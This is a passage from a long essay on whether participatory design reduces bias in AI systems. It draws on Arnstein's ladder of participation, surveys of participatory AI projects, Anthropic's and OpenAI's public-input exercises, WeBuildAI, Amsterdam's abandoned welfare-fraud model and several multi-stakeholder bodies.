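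Close colleagues can also pass a prejudice on to each other. Amnesty reports that Dutch officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", and more discussion within that office might only have made the officials surer of their suspicions.

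## Participatory design: what it promises and how it is practised

Participatory design involves affected people while developers are still deciding what a system should predict and from which data, whereas human review starts once the system has produced a recommendation. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when unions wanted a say in how employers introduced computers at work (Cooper and Zafiroglu, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, 2024). *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a different tradition in the United States, where large companies involved office workers mainly to improve their products and cut costs. The hope that participation will also reduce bias in AI is newer and relies on four mechanisms, any of which can fail while the others work.

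### Four ways participation could reduce bias

People who live with a problem may know of harms that designers miss. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) gives an example from outside AI. In the late 1960s, planners in Denver working on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. Residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education plan and agreed to create new credit institutions.

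This mechanism assumes that participants can see the harm from their own position. A job seeker at the logistics company may notice that the application form has no box for a foreign licence, but she can't see the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Unless someone gives participants the figures, they are more likely to find a cause of a disparity than the disparity itself.

Participants can also help choose the fairness measure. The depot's tool passes the four-fifths rule only if the comparison is limited to licence holders, so whoever chooses the comparison decides whether the tool passes. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which participants compared pairs of options for allocating a scarce resource. The developers trained models on the answers, so that the models could vote on each allocation in the participants'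 place.

That approach assumes that people's views are settled enough to build into a system, but many participants' priorities changed during the exercise. Someone might begin by wanting the resource close to home, then wonder whether poverty should count too. One researcher compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target". The later answers may well have been better, since people had started thinking about others. If so, a quick survey would have recorded the worse answers.

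Third, affected people can supply or correct data. Research on machine translation had long neglected many African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online as Masakhane to change this, and Birhane and colleagues use the group as a case study. Anyone could join, and members voted on meeting agendas, collected and annotated text, and evaluated the results. They produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

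Masakhane's approach works if missing data is the problem. It would not help a hiring tool trained on the ratings of supervisors who had marked women down, because more of those ratings would contain the same bias. Better data can also make a harmful system more effective. Birhane and colleagues give the example of computer vision used to target refugees.

Finally, people can refuse to hand over their data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then kept the recordings from companies, arguing that outsiders with no connection to the language would otherwise shape its future. Under their rules, Māori people must build any technology made from the data, and it must directly benefit them.

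Refusal works only if the people refusing have something the developer needs. Māori speakers had the recordings, but a job applicant who refuses the depot's tool probably loses the chance at the job. Refusing a system also leaves in place whatever bias exists without it, and at Company B that bias was larger than the system's.

### Being informed, being consulted and holding power

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, and she had seen officials use the word "participation" for almost anything. Her ladder of citizen participation ranks eight arrangements by how much power citizens have over the outcome. She calls the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation, because officials are trying to persuade people or "cure" them. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because citizens may hear and be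 heard but officials still decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

The depot's panel would be on the informing rung if the company only explained its tool, and on the consultation rung if the company asked for comments and then decided alone. It would be on the partnership rung if the company could not launch the tool without the panel's agreement.

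One of Arnstein's examples shows why this matters for bias. Officials in Providence, Rhode Island, presented a plan for six playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. Several Black representatives noticed that four of the six would be in the white district. An official answered with a long technical explanation of land costs, and the residents endorsed the plan, although federal observers thought the city could have afforded a fairer one. The residents had found the disparity themselves but had no power to make the city fix it.

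In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won a partnership. Their organisation got five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners. The committee could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with the residents. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents had angrily demanded it.

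Denver's residents changed the plan even though they were only consulted, which is a low rung on Arnstein's ladder. Participants on a low rung can therefore have influence, but it depends on the officials' goodwill. A high rung doesn't guarantee a fair result either, since a panel with full control could choose a measure that suits its own members. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, noting that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that citizens differ in what they want, as do officials.

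### What most projects let people change

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They found that participation mostly consisted of consulting people about isolated parts of a system.

| What happened in the project | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
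| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants had input on the model, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The fourth row matters most for bias. In the other 72 projects, participants could influence how the system presented its output, including any explanations, but not how it scored people. The zero in the last row is less informative than it looks, because a project whose participants rejected AI at the start would probably never have produced a paper about designing an AI system.

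Many interviewees wanted to do more but said that management targets, short funding periods and the pressure on academics to publish quickly held them back. One said that by "participatory" they often meant two hours of participation. Researchers who publish on participation are presumably keener on it than most developers, so ordinary commercial practice may be even more limited.

The most recent survey is a scoping review, which maps a field without trying to measure effects. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, searched leading venues in human-computer interaction for work published between January 2019 and July 2025. They narrowed 202 articles to 26. Ten of the 26 mainly offer theory or methods, and several involve no participants, so the number of articles is not a count of participatory projects.

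The search required the word "justice" in the abstract, which should have favoured ambitious work. Even so, Lupetti and colleagues conclude that justice-oriented participation is still more an ambition than a practice. They say that in most of the 26 articles researchers and participants simply exchange information, but they list only ten such articles. Five articles attempt or advocate a partnership with shared power. Eighteen concentrate on defining the problem, and none on assembling the data or training the model.

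The outcomes were mostly ideas, mock-ups, frameworks and critical discussion, with few working systems. The review reports no measured change in a disparity, so it can't show whether participation reduces bias. It also can't show whether practice has improved since Delgado's survey, because the two teams selected their papers very differently.

In one of the more substantial cases, researchers worked with San Diego residents who had organised to demand a role in overseeing the city's "smart" streetlights. One of the researchers sat on the steering committee of the residents' coalition. Together they made mock-ups of possible uses of the streetlights' data. The mock-ups proved most useful for showing other residents what was wrong with the city's plans.

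### Unpaid work and participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues argue in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that ordinary people already do a great deal of work for AI developers, often without pay or even knowing it. Web users classify photos to pass reCAPTCHA tests, and drivers' movements feed the traffic predictions in Google Maps. Others are paid but have little say. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped check the roughly 14 million images in ImageNet, a dataset used to train and test image-recognition systems.

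Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out and pay for the work. They call all of this work participation, to draw attention to what developers owe the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues object that people must know they are taking part for it to count as participation. This narrower definition is more useful for questions about bias, since a driver who doesn't know she is supplying data can't tell the developers what is wrong with their model. Paying her would be fairer, but it wouldn't give her a say in the model.

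Sloane's team also warns of participation-washing, which they have seen in international aid and city planning. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and the experts who run them may ignore what residents ask for. This wastes the residents' time, and it can do more lasting damage because the organisers can claim afterwards that everyone had a say. Green made a similar complaint about human oversight.

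These abuses are a reason to check claims of participation, but they don't show that participation fails when participants have influence. An outsider can ask what the participants could have changed and what did change because of them. In answer, Denver's planners could have named the credit institutions, while the teams behind many of the projects in Delgado's survey could have named only parts of the interface.

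Birhane and colleagues worry that even sincere participation can be co-opted. Masakhane's members shared their work openly, so companies with more data and computing power can use it to improve commercial products and may end up profiting most. The Māori restrictions are one answer, but if nobody else builds the tools, the community goes without them. Co-optation is a separate problem from bias. If a company uses Masakhane's data to translate Yoruba better, Yoruba speakers get a less biased product, even though they have no control over it and no share of the profit.

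### Models that people use everywhere

Participation is hardest to arrange for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that companies adapt for many uses. The depot's panel knows about licences and shift work in one region, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't tell in advance which employers, schools or hospitals will use it, so it is unclear whom to ask. Lupetti and colleagues cite a team led by Suresh, which uses the term "participatory ceiling" for the limit on how much affected communities can shape a model intended for nearly universal use.

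Participatory design also faces a financial obstacle. Software companies profit from scale because each new use of a product costs them little, and holding a proper consultation for each new setting would raise that cost. Sloane and colleagues observe that companies may therefore consult people early and then sell the product far beyond the setting where the advice applied.

An organisation that uses a large model can consult people about how it applies the model, but they cannot change what the model learned in training. If the logistics company built its hiring tool on a language model, its panel could still discuss which information the tool should consider and where to set the threshold for the shortlist. If the model rated women's CVs lower, the panel could only ask the company to correct the scores or choose another model. Delgado and colleagues doubt that methods for consulting people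 on one component can extend to decisions about a large model's purpose or training data.

### What a short consultation can find

Some researchers in Delgado's interviews defended brief sessions as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues do not accept this as a general rule, because a token session can exploit participants, reinforce existing inequalities between them or take the place of more serious participation. They recommend that each project specify what participants may decide.

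The company could still consult its panel of job seekers for a more modest purpose, by telling them openly that it has already decided to use the tool and wants help finding mistakes in it. They could then decide whether to give up an evening for that, and the company could not honestly present their attendance as approval.

Even a small panel can find common defects, because only one person has to notice each one. If a share p of applicants would recognise a certain problem, the chance that a random panel of n people includes at least one of them is

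1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 10% of applicants hold a foreign licence that the tool misreads. A panel of 12 then has a 72% chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects 2% of applicants, the chance is 22%. Inviting a different panel to each of the company's three meetings would raise the 22% to 52%, although newcomers would have less time to learn how the tool works. These figures assume that the company picks people at random and that anyone who recognises the problem speaks up. Even if a panel finds a defect, measuring how many people it harms would take data on far more applicants.

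### Who takes part

Participatory projects seldom choose their participants at random. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 practitioners who run such projects and found that the practitioners recruited mainly through organisations and communities they already knew. They usually gave priority to a system's intended users and had more trouble reaching people who were only affected by it. In medicine, that favours doctors over patients, and in hiring it would favour recruiters over applicants, who bear most of the harm if the tool is biased.

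A researcher on the resource-allocation project admitted that the team had started with the people it could easily contact. It left out the groups it most wanted to benefit. Birhane and colleagues note that the people organisers miss are typically the worst off, including those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. If their experience of the tool differs from everyone else's, recruiting a larger panel in the same way will not help much.

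Pay makes it easier for poorer people to take part. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day". The residents' organisation in Philadelphia paid its leaders $7 a meeting. In other cities, most residents didn't know they could claim babysitting and transport costs. Some residents were attending three to five meetings a week, which few people with jobs and children could keep up for long.

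Participants also need to know what they could ask for. Poor mothers repeatedly put playgrounds at the top of their wish lists in surveys, but Arnstein thought they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Job seekers who see only the tool's screens will probably comment on the screens, because nobody has told them that the company could change the threshold. Several of Delgado's interviewees relied on design specialists to explain the technology and pass on participants' views. This helps, but it also lets the specialists decide which views reach the engineers. New Haven's residents were more independent because they had $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire their own planners and consultants.

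Even well-informed participants may not speak for others. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers played children and actors played patients. One technology company asked its employees to represent their own demographic groups. Such an employee may spot an obvious mistake, which is enough when the aim is to find defects. But she has a well-paid job and may never have applied for work at a depot. If the question is how to trade off one group's interests against another's, her answer is only one person's opinion.

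Elections or membership organisations can make a representative answerable to the people she speaks for. The residents' organisation in Philadelphia was a federation of neighbourhood groups arranged in 16 local hubs, so its leaders had members to report back to. By contrast, an employee whom a manager invites to a workshop has only that manager to report to.

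## Cases in which participation was tested against bias

Almost nobody has built the same system with and without participants to isolate the effect of participation. Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 participatory AI projects in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* and call the relationship between participation and the trustworthiness of AI systems "complex and unproven". The closest study to a controlled comparison is a 2023 chatbot experiment.

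### A chatbot trained on the public's principles

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, trained its models at the time with a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers to the same prompt and picks the one that best fits a principle. Those picks then teach the final model which answers to prefer. Anthropic had compiled the existing constitution itself. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to make another from the views of the American public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

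1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the company's tools could not track. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter attracted junk answers.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements survived moderation.
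3. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second.
4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged duplicates and turned the rest into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
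5. They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds.

The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. A statement could reach that score with just over 85% agreement in both groups, or with agreement from everyone in one group and 72.3% of the other.

The researchers then tested both models for social bias using BBQ, a set of questions that can't be answered from the text, such as which of two people forgot an appointment when the reader knows only that one is old and the other young. A model that picks the old person is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions. The drop was comparatively large for disability. The public had asked for answers that suit people with disabilities, a request that Anthropic's constitution did not specifically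 mention. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%).

Since only the constitutions differed, this is good evidence that the public's text lowered the scores, but weaker evidence that public participation did. Three engineers might have achieved the same result by writing a constitution that stressed impartiality and accessibility, and the experiment had no third model to test this. It also had only one model per constitution, so it can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

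Part of the drop may also be due to reticence. The public's principles strongly emphasize objectivity, and the model trained on them declined to give an opinion on political survey questions more often than the other model did. On BBQ, "the text doesn't say" is often the unbiased answer, so a more reticent model would tend to do well.

Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so it is not known whether disabled participants influenced the principle on disability. A representative sample of the public may include few of the people a system harms.

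### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI has since collected public views on a similar scale. In February 2025 it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports an exercise that led to changes in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each drafted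 changes to reduce these disagreements. Internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI reports no test of bias before and after the changes, so the exercise provides no evidence about disparities. Participants agreed with the Model Spec 80% of the time on average, but that average could hide a disparity between groups. If 88% of participants agreed 84% of the time and the other 12% agreed only half the time, the average would still be about 80%. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreement among participants matters and leaves it to future research.

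OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". It counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept.

### Food donations allocated by vote

An older project, *WeBuildAI* (2019), gave participants' choices a more direct effect. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Sending a donation to a nearby organisation saves the volunteer a long drive, but a more distant one may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

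Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty. As in the resource-allocation project described earlier, models trained on these choices then rank recipients on the participants' behalf. The system combines the rankings using a Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three recipients, first place is worth two points, second place one and third place none.

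The researchers simulated the combined rule on the charity's past donations. Compared with the staff's decisions, the rule would have sent more food to recipients in poorer areas with worse access to food, without making the trips longer.

Few participatory projects can report a change in who gets something scarce, as this one does, though only in simulation. But the baseline was the staff's own decisions, made one donation at a time, so some of the improvement may come from having any consistent formula. A manager who cared about poverty could have written one without consulting anybody. Isolating the effect of participation would require comparing the voters' formula with that manager's.

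### How an average can overrule the people affected

Participants in WeBuildAI also had a say in how much each stakeholder group's votes should count. That choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the logistics company asks 100 people to rate two rules for its hiring tool from 0 to 10. Rule A counts a gap in employment against an applicant, and rule B ignores gaps. Twelve of the 100 have taken long breaks to care for relatives. They rate A at 1 and B at 8, while the other 88 rate A at 6 and B at 5. The averages are

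A: (88 × 6 + 12 × 1) ÷ 100 = 5.40

B: (88 × 5 + 12 × 8) ÷ 100 = 5.36.

Rule A wins, although the people it would hurt reject it and everyone else only slightly prefers it. The result is also sensitive to the mix of participants. With 13 carers and 87 others, Rule B would win by 5.39 to 5.35, so whoever recruits the participants may unintentionally decide which rule wins. Other ways of combining the same ratings also have drawbacks.

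| Method | Winner | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | A | Many mild preferences can outweigh a few strong objections |
| One vote each | A | Strength of feeling doesn't count at all |
| Average of the two groups' averages | B (6.5 to 3.5) | Each carer counts for as much as seven other people, and someone must decide who is a carer |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied group | B (5 to 1) | It would prefer a rule that everybody rates 2 to one rated 9 by the 88 and 1 by the 12 |
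| Veto for the affected group | B | The group can also block improvements, and its members may disagree |

With only two options, a Borda count gives the same result as a simple majority vote, so WeBuildAI's method would also choose A unless it gave the carers' votes extra weight. People can also exaggerate their ratings. If the 12 carers rated A at 0 and B at 10, B would win on the plain average, but A would win if the other 88 exaggerated in its favor too.

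In the process behind the public's chatbot principles, Huang and colleagues multiplied the two groups' agreement rates so that a large group could not outvote a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore a little unfair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose that 12 of 100 participants are carers, and that everyone except the carers agrees with rule A. If the software put the carers in a group of their own, the rule would score zero. If it instead split the participants into two groups of 50, with all the carers in the second, the rule would score 1 × (38 ÷ 50) = 0.76 and clear the 0.723 threshold.

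For a company worried about bias against a particular group, the easiest precaution is probably to publish that group's ratings separately. That wouldn't resolve the conflict, but someone would have to overrule the carers openly instead of letting the combined score do it. This is harder with small groups, because separate figures for 12 people are noisy and might identify them.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

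In Amsterdam, the people affected by a welfare AI system had their own committee, which officials openly overruled. The city also measured bias afterwards, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

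Caseworkers in Amsterdam pick out welfare applications that look wrong and pass them to investigators, who can request bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over this selection so that the city could investigate fewer people and find a larger share of incorrect applications. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

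The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city to stop. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council gave its advice in March 2022, after two more meetings. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating variables such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

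The city followed part of the advice. It reduced the number of variables and removed some that might lead to discrimination, including age, but it continued the project.

When the developers tested the first model that May, it showed a clear bias against migrants. How large the bias looked, and even whom it hurt, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

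| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city judged the model by the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, and people subject to the investigations could have helped make it.

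The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This nearly closed the nationality gap on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the last row and made the model less fair to full-time parents. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

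In mid-2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. On its own page, however, the city reports fewer false positives and a bias analysis that was "inconclusive".

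On bias, both descriptions may be fair. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That 22% relative difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. At rates of 20% and 24.4%, the same relative difference would be just over two standard errors and harder to dismiss. A pilot of this size can detect a large disparity but is less reliable for a moderate one.

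In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the Participation Council. The city made the changes the council had asked for but did not publish a comparison of the model before and after them, so nobody knows whether removing age reduced a disparity or whether other variables still conveyed the same information. The developers chose the fairness measure and did the reweighting. The council had asked for an end to the project 20 months before the alderman ended it, and his immediate reason was the pilot results. The city still credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the development phase. That seems right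 for the choice of variables and possibly for the politics, since Groot Wassink later said that other parties would have been right to criticise him for continuing with a biased algorithm.

Ending the project also did nothing about bias among the caseworkers, who went back to selecting applications as before. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, considers this the difficult part of the decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them. If so, there is no comparison between the model and the caseworkers for those months.

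### When participants want no system at all

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not persuaded by the argument that the old process also discriminated. The council had always said that it did, and was asking for an alternative to both the model and the existing treatment of claimants.

*Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022) reports on seven design workshops that Stapleton and colleagues held with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that predictive tools like Allegheny County's would prolong or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, and some of their alternatives to prediction involved little or no technology. Because the participants were 35 volunteers, the study can't show how common these views are among affected families,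 but it does show that some people reject the use of prediction itself when given the chance.

Most participation formats don't let people object to the system itself. In the experiment with Claude's principles, every statement had to fit the template "Choose the response that...", and the researchers removed statements that could not be carried out this way, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. "Don't build this chatbot" would have been removed for the same reason. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers that models had written. In WeBuildAI, people chose between two recipients for a donation, so their choices did not show whether they wanted an algorithm to choose at all. People who object to the whole system can only leave, and the data then cover only those who stayed. If 30 of 100 people invited leave and 56 of the other 70 approve of the result, the organisers can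 report 80% approval, although only 56% of those invited approved.

Participants in a workshop may be asked directly whether AI is needed, and their answer may still go unrecorded. Munarini ran sessions on AI in hiring, one with only four participants (*When no one shows up (at first)*, 2025). She introduced "Question Zero", which asks whether AI is needed in a given setting at all. Participants then wrote proposals in the form "A [person/role] should [action]". They could have used this form to reject AI ("the director should cancel the contract"), but the examples she quotes suggest improvements to the hiring process, such as letting candidates do the same interview in different formats.

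The organisers' position also matters. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that organisers of participatory projects struggle to fit messy contributions into the structured data that machine learning needs. They recommend ways of handling dissent from affected people "within the limits of the ML development process", which exclude a demand to end that process. Amsterdam's refusal is on record largely because the Participation Council was a standing committee with the right to give unsolicited advice. The city discontinued the council as of 2024.

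It is harder to say whether a refusal should be binding. Workshop participants face harms that error rates don't capture, such as being watched and having to prove their innocence. But other people, including children, may benefit from a system without attending the workshops about its design. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers could see a risk score. Parents' objections deserve a lot of weight, but the system also affects their children.

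A refusal is also often narrower than it sounds. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and urged it to abandon Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That question would have been outside the scope of a meeting about which of Smart Check's variables to remove.

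## Multi-stakeholder bodies and how they fail

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised one city about its own welfare system. A body that brings companies, governments and civil society together can work on rules for thousands of systems, and it might limit bias in ways that a single project's panel can't. An equality body that hears complaints about many employers can notice a pattern that a dozen job seekers would miss. When a company publicly commits to a rule, outsiders can cite that commitment if the company breaks it. A standing body can also apply what it learned from one tool to the next, whereas a design panel usually disbands when the tool launches.

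Multi-stakeholder bodies affect disparities indirectly, because they produce texts that others have to act on. The cases below mostly show whether people outside industry could change those texts.

### Face recognition in Washington

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, started a process to write rules for companies that use face recognition. The law firm Mintz (2015) describes the aim as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" that would apply the White House's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights to the technology. Industry representatives and privacy advocates met about a dozen times over the next 16 months.

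Privacy advocates and industry representatives could not agree on when a company needs permission. In June 2015 all nine privacy advocates who had taken part from the start walked out, and EFF (2015), a digital-rights group among the nine, published their joint statement. The advocates wanted companies to ask first in many contexts, but the industry side would not accept "any concrete scenario" in which permission was necessary. It would not even agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

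The trade associations defended weaker privacy protections than the companies they represented already offered. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the nine privacy advocates who quit the talks, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies turned on face recognition only for customers who opted in, partly because of state laws. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, in her *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015), blamed the design of the talks, which gave companies no incentive to accept any limit on their present or future business.

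The NTIA carried on, and Identity Week reported that it had scheduled another meeting for 28 July. A year later the process produced "best practice recommendations" instead of a code. In U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), eight advocates and groups responded that the text did not deserve that name. NTIA's list of meeting documents, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, shows that an industry association had submitted a paper with a very similar title in June 2014, but it doesn't show how much of that paper's content remained in the final text.

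These talks were about privacy. A rule requiring permission would have let people avoid a system that often misidentifies people like them, but it would not have made the system more accurate.

### New York City's task force

New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force to recommend how the city should review the automated systems its agencies use. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) gives risk assessments of children and the classification of jail inmates as examples. The task force's members worked for 18 months as volunteers.

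Members of New York City's task force on automated decision systems had no right to a list of the systems the city used. InfoQ (2018) reports that the mayor's office had kept mandatory reporting by agencies out of the law, arguing that it would reveal proprietary information. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, complained to the city council about how little information they had received. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), they warned that without real cases the task force's recommendations would be generic ones that anyone could have written from existing research.

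The city disputes this account. A spokesperson said in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* that the task force had reviewed specific examples from transport, policing, education and emergency management. Both accounts may be accurate, since the testimony came seven months before the final report and the task force could have reviewed a few examples without having a full inventory. A few examples also can't reveal a disparity between groups of people.

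According to *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), a critical account by the New York privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, the task force's members never agreed on what counts as an automated decision system. The term was hard to define because even a consequential tool can be very simple. The bail tool in the mid-Atlantic study only added up points, which a clerk could do in a spreadsheet, so a definition broad enough to cover it would also cover many harmless spreadsheets.

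The final report appeared in November 2019. CIDOB's short summary, *NYC ADS Task Force Report*, groups the report's recommendations under building the city's capacity, broadening public discussion and formalising the management of these systems. The spokesperson called this an "overwhelming consensus", while the privacy group thought the city could have produced such broad ideas without a task force. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research centre, published a "shadow report" the following month and called the public record of the process insufficient.

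### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss the effects of AI and agree on good practice. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, and VentureBeat (2020) reports that over half were non-profit, civic or human-rights groups. These groups were not in charge, even though they were the majority.

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in 2020. When it joined, it wrote that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter, it said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or encouraged them to consult or respond to civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the Partnership, which had published educational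 material on face recognition, took no position on whether anyone should use it. The Partnership's members included groups campaigning for bans as well as two of the best-known vendors, Amazon and Microsoft.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that its work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled the issue internally. That may well be true, but she would not name the companies, so outsiders can't check. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of face recognition to US police that June, during nationwide protests, which suggests that public pressure influenced them more than discussion within the Partnership.

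The Partnership could take a position when its members were less divided, as when it opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment. It is doubtful that this position would reduce bias, because most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study had larger racial gaps than the tool. Consulting civil society does not guarantee that a body will recommend the less biased option.

### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

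The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems. The details come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. The European Commission asked it for standards, including ones on risk management, data and human oversight. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it complies. The committee will therefore decide much of what human review means in practice.

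CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people involved. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of them for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), mostly by searching LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, who together made up 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, from civil society. The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the total at more than 200.

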